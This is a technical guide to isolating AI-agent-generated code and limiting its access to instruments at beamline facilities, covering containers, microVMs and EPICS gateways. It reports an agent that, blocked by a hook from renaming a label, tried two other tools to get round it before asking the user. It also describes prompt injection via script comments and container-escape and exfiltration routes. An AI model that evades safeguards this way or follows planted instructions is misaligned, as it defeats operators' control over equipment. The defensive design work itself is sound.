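Even well-separated services can cause harm without a break-in if a trusted program uses its own rights on behalf of a less trusted caller. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls such a program a confused deputy and gives the example of a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it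 had no way to match its rights to particular requests.

Suppose a visiting scientist may move only their own beamline's insertion device, while the write-enabled execution service may move every beamline's. The scientist asks for a sweep, and the agent picks the neighbouring device, as in fault 5. The execution service sends the command under its own identity, and the EPICS server accepts the value because the service has write permission. Nothing checks whether the scientist may move that device, and the server's log records the service's name but not the scientist's.

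One remedy is to attach the user's identity to each request and check it where the write happens. Another is to issue rights for a single run, such as permission to move one named device between two gap values for the next hour. Hardy favoured the general idea behind the second remedy, that a caller should pass the name of a resource together with the right to use it.

The agent can be a confused deputy too, because it acts with the scientist's rights but also reads text that other people wrote. If it follows an instruction in an old script's comment to open another shutter on the same beamline, the request arrives under the scientist's name and passes an identity check. Limiting the agent's rights to the approved run would block the request, unless that run included the shutter.

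### Lightfall: the agent acts with the user's rights

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a beamline control platform that limits what the agent can do according to who is logged in. The agent runs inside the application and uses the same programming interface as the on-screen buttons. When a user logs in, a separate login service issues a token, which the programming interface checks before allowing an operation. A staff member's token allows the agent to set devices and abort scans, while an ordinary user's token does not. Long motor moves also need a confirmation in the chat. Lightfall has been in testing since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, an experimental station at the ALS.

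This largely prevents the visiting scientist's problem, because the agent can't use permissions that the scientist lacks. It does less to enforce least privilege. A staff scientist who only wants a temperature reading still gives the agent a token that lets it move motors. An outside agent, such as a copy of Claude Code on the scientist's laptop, receives the same session tokens once the scientist approves the connection and stays authorised until the Lightfall session ends.

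Lightfall is also meant to let the agent write new control panels during an experiment, which creates a larger gap. It saves each panel as a Python file and loads it into the running application. Before accepting the file, a tool checks its syntax, imports it and looks for a valid panel or other plugin. Importing a Python file executes its top-level statements, so some of the code runs before the file is accepted. Once loaded, the panel shares a process with the agent and the device controls. A faulty or hostile panel could open its own EPICS connection and bypass the interface that checks the token.

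The user sees the proposed code and can refuse it, but may miss a mistake. In a May 2026 session, a scientist asked for a panel to transfer samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent marked one uncertain device name for checking but assigned the wrong device to another control without warning. The scientist later corrected both. In the same session, a hook blocked the agent from renaming a label. The agent tried to rename it with two other tools, which hooks also blocked, and only then asked the user how to proceed. If the hooks had covered only the editing tool, the change would have gone through.

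Pandolfi and colleagues leave protection against damage and injury to the device controllers and the separate hardware safety systems, and do not present these permissions as a primary safety mechanism. They tested the panel-writing agent informally, with about 10 to 20 requests and a developer present to step in.

### A laboratory agent that can only propose

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, put more distance between the agent and the instrument. Their agent chose which samples to measure on a machine that separates a chemical mixture and weighs its molecules. A chemist first approved a campaign, which fixed the sample wells, the measuring method, the volume per injection and the maximum number of injections. After that, the agent could submit measurements without asking each time. Every submission went through three stages:

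1. The agent's own process checked the request against the campaign limits and the emergency stop.
2. A database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to a project the user could access.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument, checked the method against an allowlist and made sure that the queue had room.

The agent never sent commands directly to the instrument. In the main trial, it made 20 injections under the campaign and once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. The software refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. The others were routine conflicts, such as a well already in the queue or an instrument that another session was using.

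The trial therefore shows that the checks catch ordinary mistakes and that the agent can continue after a refusal. It is weaker evidence of how the checks would handle a hijacked agent, because the agent in the trial never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its limit. Nobody tried the emergency stop either.

Nine of the 12 refusals came from checks in the agent process and three from the instrument's computer. A hostile package that took over the agent process could skip the checks there. The instrument's computer would still refuse an unlisted method, but in Liu and colleagues' design the agent process checks the number of injections and whether the wells are approved. OpenSSH's designers would have put those checks in the service that controls the instrument.

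The campaign limits could also be changed without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted every well measured, which meant raising the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new number directly into the campaign record. The change was legitimate, but anyone else with write access to that record could have made it too. The agent service may well have that access, since it stores the plans and the campaign's running record in a database. A builder who copies this design should let only the approval step change the limits, and should include a way to amend them there so that nobody needs to edit the record by hand.

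## Configuring the container that runs the generated code

The Linux kernel enforces limits on the execution service's rights only as far as the container's start-up settings specify them. By default, a container started with only an image name has a route to the internet and no memory limit. A script that only draws a plot needs neither internet access nor unlimited memory.

### What the kernel does when a container starts

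A Linux container is made by combining several kernel features. When an administrator types `podman run`, Podman unpacks the image and passes the settings to a smaller program called the runtime, usually crun or runc. The runtime combines these features and then starts the script.

1. Namespaces restrict what the script can find. Each one gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine normally shares. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. A mount namespace gives the script its own tree of files, and a process-ID namespace hides the host's other programs from it. A new network namespace has no connection to anything until the runtime adds one.
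2. Control groups limit how much the script can use. The kernel counts the memory, processor time and number of processes in each group and enforces a ceiling on each. Without this step, a script that can't find any of the host's files could still use up all of its memory.
3. Capabilities divide root's powers into separate pieces. CAP_NET_ADMIN, for example, lets a program reconfigure the network. The runtime removes the pieces the script shouldn't have.
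4. A system-call filter restricts what the script can ask of the kernel. A program makes a system call whenever it opens a file or a connection, and the kernel compares each call with the filter's rules. This also reduces the amount of kernel code in which a script could exploit a bug.
5. User-ID mapping translates account numbers. Linux identifies accounts by number, and root is number 0. With a mapping, account 0 inside the container can be an ordinary account on the host.

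Many Linux distributions include a security module, SELinux or AppArmor, that restricts which files a container's processes can use, even where the normal file permissions would allow access.

All of these protections depend on the shared kernel, so a serious kernel bug can defeat them all at once. Jefferson Lab's *Container Hands-on Lab* has students verify that the kernel is shared by checking the kernel version inside a container, which matches that of the host (or of the virtual machine that runs the containers).

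### What rootless operation changes

Docker normally starts containers through a background service with root rights, and root inside the container is also root on the host unless an administrator has set up a mapping. In rootless operation, which the ALS uses, an ordinary account starts the container. Creating most types of namespace requires a powerful capability, but since Linux 3.8 any account has been able to create a user namespace. Podman creates a user namespace first, and inside it has the capabilities to create the other namespaces. These capabilities give it no extra power over the host.

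An unprivileged account is worth using even inside a rootless container, because it limits what a script can reach if it escapes. Suppose the execution service runs under an account called `agentrun`, and the administrator has reserved account numbers 100000 to 165535 for its containers. By default, root inside the container is `agentrun` on the host, and account 1000 inside is account 100999 outside. A script that escapes while running as the container's root therefore becomes `agentrun`, which owns the settings of every run, whereas one running as account 1000 becomes an account that owns only the folders Podman gave it.

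The user ID mapping often causes trouble when a laboratory moves an image from Docker to Podman. The tutorial *Docker, Podman & Kubernetes* describes images with a start-up script that creates a user with the same user ID as the person on the host. Under Docker, this keeps output files from belonging to root. Under rootless Podman, the new user can't write to the output folder. Jefferson Lab's exercise for Podman has students create an empty test file in the mounted folder before running any analysis, and fix the permissions if that fails.

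Rootless operation also carries a security risk, because user namespaces let ordinary accounts reach kernel code that previously only root could reach. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists systems that allow unprivileged user namespaces among those exposed to a group of flaws that can give an ordinary user root rights. A tester can run `unshare --user true` inside the container to check whether generated code can create further namespaces. If the command succeeds, a stricter system-call filter can block it.

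### A configuration for analysis code

The command below starts a container for a script that reads archive data and draws a plot, such as the last of the three gap-sweep programs. It assumes rootless Podman and two new folders for each run.

```
podman run --name run-0042 \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --read-only --read-only-tmpfs=false \
  --volume /srv/runs/0042/in:/in:ro \
  --volume /srv/runs/0042/scratch:/scratch:rw,U \
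  --env HOME=/scratch --env TMPDIR=/scratch \
  --http-proxy=false \
  --cap-drop=all \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=4g --memory-swap=4g \
  --pids-limit=256 --cpus=2 \
  --timeout=600 \
  --network=archive-only \
  localhost/beam-analysis \
  python /in/script.py
```

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| `--user` | The script runs as an ordinary account inside the container as well as outside it. |
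| `--read-only` and `--read-only-tmpfs=false` | The script can't change Python, its libraries or any start-up file. The second option removes the writable temporary folders that Podman otherwise adds. |
| `/in` with `ro` | The script can read its input data and its own text but can't alter either. |
| `/scratch` with `rw,U` | This is the one place for results. `U` gives the folder to the container's account so that the script can write there. |
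| `--env` | Temporary files and library caches go to the scratch folder. No line passes on a key or password. |
| `--http-proxy=false` | Podman otherwise copies the host's proxy settings into the container, and these sometimes include a password. |
| `--cap-drop=all` | An analysis script needs none of root's powers, including the few that Podman leaves in place by default. |
| `no-new-privileges` | A program in the image, such as `sudo`, can't raise the script's rights. |
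| `--memory` and `--memory-swap` | The script gets 4 GB. Setting both to the same value keeps it from using the disk as extra memory. |
| `--pids-limit` and `--cpus` | A script that keeps starting processes soon reaches a ceiling, and a busy one leaves processor time for other programs. |
| `--timeout` | Podman kills the container after ten minutes. |
| `--network` | The container joins a network that leads only to the data archive. |

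The command doesn't include a system-call filter because Podman applies its default one unless someone turns it off. On hosts with SELinux, each folder also needs a `Z` option, which labels it for this container. Without the label, the script can't read its input. A common but poor remedy is to switch off SELinux's protection for the whole container.

The right limits depend on what the code does and where it runs. Threads count towards the process limit, and numerical libraries often start one thread per processor core, so a limit that works on a laptop can stop a script on a large server. Limits on a rootless container also require the host to let ordinary accounts manage their own control groups, which older systems may not do. Running a script that deliberately exceeds each limit will show whether the limit is enforced.

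The administrator creates the `archive-only` network with Podman's `--internal` option, which gives it no route to other networks. A small proxy container joins both this network and an outer one, and forwards only read requests to the archive. Tests of this setup should include looking up an outside host name, because a script can send data out by hiding it in the name it looks up. If the agent has already fetched the archive data into `/in`, as it did for the gap sweep, `--network=none` is simpler and provides stronger isolation.

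None of these settings limits disk space. A loop that writes to `/scratch` can fill the host's disk, so the folder should be on a separate partition or have a quota. Printed output needs a size limit too if Podman saves it to a log.

Du and colleagues recommend most of the same measures, including read-only inputs, designated output folders and limits on memory, processes and time. OSG, which pools computers for research, also runs its container as account 1000 and recommends a dedicated scratch disk. By contrast, Osprey's published template for its read-only Jupyter container sets no resource limits, drops no capabilities and leaves the container's root file system writable. Its settings also keep one container running for many scripts, so one script's leftover files and processes can affect the next. The template uses the Compose file format, which has equivalents for most of the settings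 above, though a Jupyter server needs a few writable folders.

The ten-minute limit is also the default in Osprey's *Python Execution Service*, the guide to how the framework currently runs scripts. It is reasonable for analysis but not for the gap sweep, which needs at least six minutes per insertion device for waiting and measuring alone. If one script swept several devices, the limit would stop it during the second device at the latest and leave the magnets wherever they were. A container that can move equipment needs a longer limit and a plan for when it expires.

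### Faults 1 to 3 in this container

In fault 1, the script keeps adding archive data to a list. When the script reaches its 4 GB memory limit, the kernel kills it and leaves the host's other programs running. The user sees the run stop with no plot and no Python error message, because Python had no chance to write one. Podman reports exit status 137, which only means that something killed the process. An agent that receives an empty result may run the same script again. The execution service should therefore check Podman's record of whether memory was the cause and return a message such as "The script exceeded its 4 GB memory limit."

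In fault 2, a clean-up step deletes files at a wrong path. If the path is a host folder that isn't mounted in the container, Python reports that it doesn't exist. If the path is under `/in`, the user sees the error `Read-only file system` and the data stay intact. The deletion succeeds only if the path is under `/scratch`, and then it removes only this run's own results. Some clean-up functions can be set to ignore errors, in which case the user would see nothing unusual, but the host's files would still be safe.

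In fault 3, the script tries to collect credentials and post them to an outside address. Its environment contains a few paths but no keys, and the connection fails with an error such as `Network is unreachable` or a failed name lookup. A user who asked for a plot should treat an attempt to reach an unfamiliar address as a warning and report it.

Confidential measurements in `/in` can still leave the facility even when the container has no network connection. Whatever the script prints goes back to the agent, and the agent service may send it on to a commercial model provider.

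The other route is the scratch folder. A script can leave a symbolic link there, named `plot.png`, that points to another path, such as a key file in an operator's home directory. The key file doesn't exist inside the container, but a program on the host that opens the plot will follow the link and may read the key. The program that collects results should refuse links and accept only ordinary files of the expected types.

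### Devices, drivers and other laboratory exceptions

The analysis container needs no access to hardware. Laboratories often want a container to do more, but adding a single option can undo much of the configuration.

Many small instruments connect through a USB or serial port. Podman's `--device` option can pass a single port into the container, but a script that can open a serial port can send the instrument any command it accepts, including commands the facility's own software would never send. The instrument at `/dev/ttyUSB0` may also change after someone unplugs a cable, so a script that uses the expected port name can command a different device, much as in fault 5. Linux also offers names based on a device's serial number, which are safer.

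Some USB libraries look for instruments in the folder that lists every USB device, so people are tempted to mount that folder or even all of the host's `/dev`. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), a security advisory for the container runtime runc, describes mounting the host's `/dev` as neither particularly safe nor recommended. A better arrangement is to give the port to a small server program that accepts a few checked commands, and to give the generated code access only to that server.

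When a device won't open, the usual quick fix is the `--privileged` option, which restores the capabilities, turns off the system-call filter and the security module's restrictions, and exposes the host's devices. If root started the container, the script can then usually take over the host. A rootless container still limits the script to the rights of the account that started the container.

Host networking is popular with EPICS users because Channel Access searches often rely on broadcasts, which don't normally leave a container's private network. With `--network=host`, the script uses the host's network connections and can reach everything the host can, including services that accept connections only from the host itself. Osprey's change to localhost binding therefore gives no protection against the script. The outgoing connection in fault 3 would succeed on a host with internet access.

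The execution container should never contain the container engine's control socket, a special file through which programs send commands to Docker or Podman. An agent that manages containers may ask for access to it, but anyone who can write to Docker's socket can usually start a new container with the host's entire disk mounted in it. Some sites use a plugin to refuse dangerous requests. The April issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw that let malformed requests get past some of these plugins, and warns that prompt injection could lead an agent to exploit it.

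Shared data folders weaken the container's isolation more gradually. Mounting a beamline's whole data directory saves staff from copying files, but it lets a script read other groups' measurements and, if the mount is writable, delete them. Network file servers often don't recognise a rootless container's mapped user IDs, so writes fail and someone then makes the folder writable for everyone. Copying the inputs for each run avoids both problems. If the data are too large to copy, the next best choice is to mount only that experiment's folder, read-only.

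Old vendor drivers are harder to containerize. Du and colleagues mention instruments that depend on legacy x86 libraries or old versions of Python. An image can include those but not an old kernel, so a driver that needs a particular kernel module, or Windows, has to stay on its old machine or run in a virtual machine. That machine may no longer receive security updates, which is one more reason to keep generated code off it and send requests through a separate tool server.

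### Osprey's fallback to a local subprocess

These protections apply only if the script runs in the container. Osprey's guide describes container execution as the default and the strongest isolation it offers. When containers are unavailable, the service falls back to a local subprocess, an ordinary program that the Osprey server starts on its own machine. An unfinished installation may therefore run its scripts locally, since local execution needs no setup and container execution works only after someone configures the Jupyter addresses.

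After the fallback, Osprey still scans the text of the code for dangerous patterns such as starting other programs, rejects writes it detects in read-only mode, and kills the process when it exceeds its time limit. A wrapper around the script also checks values that go through one common EPICS function against a database of limits. But the operating system now restricts the script's use of files, memory and the network only as much as it restricts the account that runs Osprey.

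Faults 1 to 3 then have different results. The growing list can use up the host's memory well before the ten minutes are over. The clean-up step can delete anything the account can delete, and because local scripts start in the project's main folder, a wrong relative path can point to the agent's settings and records. The script may also inherit the model key, as in Osprey's single-container recipe, and with fault 3 it can then send the key over the network.

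The user might not notice the change. The guide's list of what the tool returns includes the output, any errors and a status, but not where the script ran. To check for the fallback, the user can stop the Jupyter containers and submit a script that prints the machine's name and the current account. If the script runs, the fallback is active.

The guide doesn't mention a setting that stops scripts from running in a local subprocess. One option is to put the Osprey server itself in a restricted container, which would also limit the subprocess. But that container still holds whatever the server needs, possibly including keys, so refusing to run the script is safer. The user then sees an error and calls someone, which takes a few minutes during routine work. The delay is more serious during a fault on a running accelerator, so operators should have a way to do the analysis without the agent.

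### Flaws in container runtimes and the kernel

A correct configuration can still fail if the software that enforces it has a bug. Sarai's November 2025 advisory describes three serious flaws in runc that could each let a container take control of the host. Similar bugs existed in crun, the runtime that Podman often uses.

An attacker would need to control the image or how the runtime mounts files to exploit the flaws. Generated code in the configuration above controls neither, but an agent allowed to write and build its own image recipe does have such control, because recipes can include mount settings. The recommended defences varied between the flaws but included running as an ordinary user, using user namespaces and running rootless, and the worked configuration does all three.

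Two more advisories followed in June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, reported a minor runc flaw that let a malicious image delete certain files or create certain links on the host. Docker's way of setting up containers happened to prevent this, but Podman's did not. User namespaces again limited the damage. Karp (2026), in *Patch releases addressing CVE-2026-50195*, announced fixes for that flaw and four others in containerd, which Docker and many Kubernetes clusters use to manage containers. Three of the five flaws were critical. One could lead to a command running on the host, and another could add host devices and folders to a container. All five required a specially prepared image or a saved copy of a container, so a facility that ran only images it had built from trusted parts was much less exposed.

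Kernel flaws are a bigger worry for generated code, because an attacker may be able to exploit them from an ordinary script in a trusted image. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a security company's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. The count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers give vulnerability numbers to many ordinary bug fixes, and most of these bugs don't allow an escape. But AI models are making the dangerous ones cheaper to exploit. Hackaday reported in November that an unreleased OpenAI model, in a test run in October 2026, produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account root access on a standard desktop Linux, at about $1,279 each.

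Some of those exploits would probably fail in a tightly configured container. One flaw that Cybernews describes requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which the worked configuration removes. Another, Fragnesia, is in a kernel module that Amazon Linux doesn't provide, according to AWS (2026). Administrators can therefore reduce the risk by removing modules the host doesn't need.

Neither measure replaces updates, and a kernel update usually takes effect only after a restart. Control room staff dislike restarting computers during a run. If the execution service runs on its own machine, with no operator displays or data acquisition, staff can restart that machine at almost any time. The separate machine would also give a script that escapes the container access to little of value.

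### Bubblewrap, gVisor and small virtual machines

Containers are one of several ways to isolate a script. Du and colleagues suggest Bubblewrap for agent-generated code on the host computer. This small Linux program starts another program in new namespaces with only selected folders visible. It needs no image or background service, so it suits a beamline computer where installing Podman would be difficult. They caution that it provides isolation mechanisms but not a complete security policy, so the builder has to choose every mount, set memory limits by other means and supply any system-call filter. They advise treating its configuration as security-relevant code.

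gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the script's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real one. Many exploits for the Linux kernel then have nothing to act on. The extra step slows programs that read many small files or make many network requests, and some programs need system calls that gVisor doesn't support.

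A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each script its own Linux kernel on simulated hardware. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes how Firecracker, Amazon's open-source microVM software, uses the host kernel's built-in support for virtual machines. A companion program called the jailer confines Firecracker in case a script escapes from the microVM. Kata Containers also runs code in small virtual machines but accepts ordinary container images.

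| | Separation from the host | Typical start-up | USB and serial devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Namespaces on the shared kernel | Milliseconds | Direct access to any device the builder exposes |
| Rootless container | Namespaces, resource limits and a default system-call filter on the shared kernel | Under a second | Direct access within the rights of the account that starts it |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | Similar to a container | Very limited |
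| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | None in Firecracker; larger virtual machines can take over a USB device |

The start-up times are order-of-magnitude figures and don't come from a single benchmark. Firecracker's specification allows up to 125 milliseconds, under favourable settings, between the start command and the first program running in the virtual machine. Importing Python's numerical and plotting libraries often takes longer than that, and three calls to a language model take longer still. Start-up time is therefore a weak reason to choose the less isolated option for a script that runs once per request. A facility can check this on its own hardware by timing a container and a microVM that each start Python and exit.

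Virtual machines have had flaws too. AWS disclosed one in the jailer in January 2026. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described another, in Firecracker, that might let someone with root rights in the virtual machine run code on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports a complete escape through the part of the host's kernel that handles a virtual machine's network packets. The researcher had run Firecracker as root and without the jailer, which production systems should not do. The fix was still to update the host's kernel and restart, which containers also require.

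Shared folders are another weak point. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* reports that in one version of Kata, root in a container could use the folder-sharing service to create a symbolic link on the host and eventually run code there. Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating AI agents, had two flaws that let links cross the boundary of the shared workspace. CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes* gives the more serious one, which affected macOS, a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Docker advised users who couldn't update at once to work on a cloned copy of the files and add no writable host folders, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026). The scratch folder therefore needs the same care in a virtual machine as in a container.

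The rootless container above is a reasonable choice for analysis requested by the facility's own staff, if someone keeps the host updated. gVisor or a microVM is worth the extra work when scripts may install outside packages or the agent reads text from visitors, because a hostile script is much more likely in those cases. Bubblewrap is useful for confining a single tool on an instrument computer, but the tool still shares the host's kernel, and a compromise is often most harmful on that computer.

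Device access matters less at an EPICS facility than in a small laboratory. The gap-sweep script needs no USB port or vendor driver. Even in a microVM with only a disk and a network connection, it could move every magnet reachable over that connection.

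## Restricting the network connection to the instrument

The kernel can block the gap-sweep script from connecting to the EPICS servers, but it does not check the messages sent over an open connection. The servers accept valid requests from any program, whether or not anyone has reviewed its code.

This openness is deliberate. *Control Systems and Data Management for High-Power Laser Facilities* (2023) describes the Gemini laser at the UK's Central Laser Facility, where "any EPICS-aware software on the network can read and write EPICS PVs". Staff can therefore add instruments without disrupting the laser. Some writes could damage the laser, so its control system has a private network. The rest of the site can only read the system's values, through a gateway, which is a server between two networks that passes on only the control-system requests its rules allow.

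An agent's code needs a similar arrangement that also permits a few writes. The EPICS servers have their own access rules, but these rely largely on information the client supplies.

### What an EPICS server checks

Once the script has found the PV's server by name and connected to it over Channel Access, the access check takes three steps:

1. The EPICS library in the script sends a user name and a host name over the new connection.
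2. When the library asks for a PV, the server compares the two names with its rules and reports whether this client may read, write or do both.
3. For a read, the server returns the current value. For a write, known in EPICS as a put, it checks the client's rights again before it stores the new value.

The rules in step 2 make up EPICS access security. An administrator assigns each PV's record, its entry in the server's database, to a group, and the group's rules grant reading or writing. According to EPICS's *Release Notes*, a rule can require a user name from one list, a host from another, and a true result from a calculation on other PVs. A rule grants access only when all its conditions hold. A facility could use the calculation to allow gap changes only while the machine is reserved for studies. A group without rules allows all access, so an administrator who creates a group and forgets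 to add rules leaves its records open.

The weak point is step 1. The library normally takes the user name from the account that runs the script and the host name from the computer's settings. In a container, both names are the container's own, and the default host name is a random-looking string. A script can also skip the library, open its own connection and send the names of an operator and a control-room computer. The ordinary PVAccess login has the same weakness because the client supplies its own credentials. The Secure PVAccess documentation lists this mode as unauthenticated.

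Administrators can configure an EPICS server to use the connection's network address instead of the host name the client claims. An address is harder to fake, but a container on an ordinary private network usually shares its host's address when it connects to machines outside that network. If an operator's screen runs on the same computer, both connections reach the server from the same address. The execution service therefore needs its own machine, or at least its own address.

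In 2023 a physicist asked on the EPICS mailing list whether Channel Access rules were enough to protect equipment from a machine-learning program. Einstein-Curtis (2023), in *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, replied that he would rather rely on a controller that cannot output anything damaging than use access controls as the primary safeguard. He valued access rules for catching mistakes, such as a write to the wrong PV, and would put a proxy with those rules on the controller's own machine. That suits a program with a few known outputs, but generated code has no fixed set of outputs, and if it shares a machine with the proxy, it may be able to change the proxy's settings or bypass it.

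### Encrypted PVAccess in 2026

Certificates would prevent false names, at least for PVAccess. Channel Access predates the usual encryption standards, and *TLS/SSL protocols for EPICS* (Johnson, 2025) says it will probably never support encrypted or signed messages.

A project led from SLAC has built Secure PVAccess, an extension to PVAccess. *EPICS Cybersecurity Update* (McIntyre, 2025) describes it as TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, combined with a system for issuing and managing certificates. The client and the server can each prove their identity with a certificate, and the access rules can then refer to that identity.

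The developers of Secure PVAccess described it as "production-grade cybersecurity" in a September 2025 abstract in JACoW's *WEBG MC06 Infrastructure and Cyber Security* (2025). Johnson was more cautious in November, reporting that several sites were trying it out and that the project wanted more testers to make it ready for production. At that time, no released version of EPICS or of PVXS, the newer PVAccess library, included it. The release notes for EPICS 7.0.10, which the EPICS website dates to 4 February 2026, list no encryption for PVAccess, and the announcement of PVXS 1.5 describes bug fixes. A facility planning a deployment in 2026 should treat Secure PVAccess as software under test unless the release it installs documents the feature.

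*Secure integration of SLAC S3DF with EPICS control systems* (Williams and Zhou, 2025) describes a first phase that connects programs on an outside computing network to PVAccess gateways for production accelerators. Each program proves its identity to SLAC's login system and then receives a short-lived certificate. Central lists of users and hosts determine what the certificate's holder may do. An execution service could obtain a certificate for each run in the same way.

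According to the Secure PVAccess documentation, a connection falls back to unencrypted TCP when TLS is not configured or a certificate is invalid. Unless the write rule requires a certificate, a generated script can therefore connect without TLS and claim any name. If EPICS 7.0.10 does not recognise the certificate condition, the rule never matches and so grants no access.

Anyone who holds a certificate's private key can use the certificate. If the EPICS library runs inside the script's process, the script can usually read the key too. A certificate that expires with the run limits how long a stolen key can be used. It still identifies only the service that sent a command, so the server will accept a wrong gap from a correctly identified container.

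### Other instrument protocols

Many laboratories use no EPICS at all, and their instruments vary widely in what they verify.

| Protocol | How a client identifies itself | Encryption | What this means for generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Access | User name and host name that the client supplies | None | A script can claim another identity. |
| SCPI text commands over a raw socket, common on power supplies and oscilloscopes | Not at all | None | Any program that reaches the port can send any command, including a reset. |
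| Tango, a control system used at many European light sources | Login name and address, which the client's library looks up in an access service | None in the standard protocol | The client's own library applies the answer, so a script with a modified library can ignore it. |
| OPC UA, common in industrial equipment | Certificates for programs; passwords, certificates or tokens for users | Optional | The protection is strong if the administrator turns off the unsecured mode and anonymous login. |
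| SiLA 2, for laboratory robots and analysers | The server presents a certificate; user login is an optional feature | TLS | Encryption hides the traffic but does not limit what a connected client may do. |

Individual products may be more or less secure than these descriptions suggest. Some newer test instruments support HiSLIP 2.0, a protocol that can add a login and encryption to SCPI commands, while some OPC UA devices ship with the unsecured mode on. A tester can check whether a device is protected by trying to read a harmless value from an unapproved computer without credentials.

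A firewall can block an SCPI instrument completely, but it usually can't make one read-only, because the query that reads a voltage and the command that changes it are both lines of text sent to the same port. To allow only reads, the facility needs a small server between the agent and the instrument, as it does for a serial port. This server filters requests as a gateway does for EPICS.

### Name search and container networks

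Channel Access clients often find servers by broadcasting a message to every computer on the local network. EPNix's *Channel Access gateway setup*, a guide to running EPICS on the Linux distribution NixOS, gives instructions for opening TCP port 5064 for connections and UDP ports 5064 and 5065 for searches and related announcements.

These broadcasts don't reach the EPICS server from a container's private network, so the script reports the gap PV as disconnected even though the server is running and the host can reach it. Host networking clears the error immediately but removes the container's network isolation.

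The better remedy is to tell the library where to search. In the *Gateway Users Guide* by Evans (2005), a client uses two environment variables:

```
EPICS_CA_ADDR_LIST=10.20.2.1
EPICS_CA_AUTO_ADDR_LIST=NO
```

One setting in the EPICS client holds the gateway's address, and another turns off the search of the local network. The client then sends its search as an ordinary message to one address, which a container network can forward. Listing the addresses of the EPICS servers themselves is less reliable, because several servers on one computer may share the search port, and a message sent to that computer may reach only one of them.

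These variables make the connection work but don't restrict it, because generated code can change them before it loads the library. A firewall outside the container has to block every address on the control network except the gateway's. Blocking only port 5064 would miss PVAccess, which normally uses ports 5075 and 5076, and any Channel Access server that has moved to another port because the standard one was taken.

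### A dedicated gateway for agents

Du and colleagues recommend a separate EPICS gateway for agent traffic. It would expose a named subset of PVs, read-only by default, and allow writes only to the channels a particular workflow needs. The facility could also log and rate-limit the agent's traffic separately from everyone else's. Du and colleagues consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the agent's tools as a second layer. They present it as a design and do not report operating one.

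The components are well tested, however. Evans reported that about 60 gateways ran at the APS in the mid-2000s. The main one gave people in the office building read access to the accelerator. Each experimental team had a separate gateway that let it read the accelerator's PVs and write to its own. An agent would be another client group, with a shorter list of permitted PVs.

NSLS-II, a synchrotron on Long Island, uses pairs of gateways for staff who work from virtual desktops. In their JACoW abstract, Derbenev, Shafer and Wilkins describe one gateway on the desktop network and another on the isolated control network for each beamline and for the accelerator. PVs are read-only by default, but members of a beamline's staff group have write access to that beamline. Software generates the network settings, PV lists and access rules from templates, so someone is less likely to forget a rule on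 one of the many gateways.

Evans explains that an EPICS server behind a gateway treats the gateway as just another client, so the server's log will normally show the gateway's identity and not the visiting scientist's. The gateway must therefore keep the detailed log and apply any rules about individual users. Its rules add to the server's rules and cannot override them. *Improving the Security and Performance of the BaBar Detector Controls System* describes how a team moved the particle detector's controls behind a gateway and preserved the restrictions on users by combining all the individual servers' access files into one for the gateway.

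Installing a gateway does not by itself restrict anything. The basic configuration in the EPNix guide listens on all network interfaces and forwards every Channel Access request. A Channel Access gateway also does not filter PVAccess traffic. Many EPICS 7 servers offer the same records over both protocols, so the facility needs a PVAccess gateway with matching rules or a firewall that blocks PVAccess.

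The gateway start-up options that Evans lists include a log of writes but no limit on their rate. A firewall can limit the number of packets or new connections, but it does not normally distinguish reads from writes within an open connection. A limit such as one gap change every five seconds therefore requires either a modified gateway or enforcement in the software that checks commands before they reach the gateway.

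### Example rules for the gap sweep

The analysis programs and the sweep program can run in separate containers on separate networks, each with its own gateway. The analysis gateway allows only reading. Only machines on the sweep network can reach the sweep gateway's agent-facing address. The rules can then depend on which network a request comes from, so a script can't gain extra access by giving a false user name.

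The gateway for the sweep uses two files. The first lists the PVs that the gateway makes visible to clients. The names are invented, and this sweep covers only insertion device 4.

```
EVALUATION ORDER DENY, ALLOW
.*                     DENY
ID[0-9][0-9]:GAP:RBV   ALLOW  READONLY
BL31:BEAM:SIZEY        ALLOW  READONLY
ID04:GAP:SET           ALLOW  SWEEP
```

The gateway starts from a refusal of every name and then allows three exceptions: the actual gaps of all insertion devices, the vertical beam size at beamline 3.1, and the setpoint of device 4. The last word on each of those lines is a group, which the second file defines:

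```
ASG(DEFAULT)  { RULE(1, READ) }
ASG(READONLY) { RULE(1, READ) }
ASG(SWEEP) {
  INPA(AGENT:RUN:ID04)
  RULE(1, READ)
  RULE(1, WRITE, TRAPWRITE) { CALC("A=1") }
}
```

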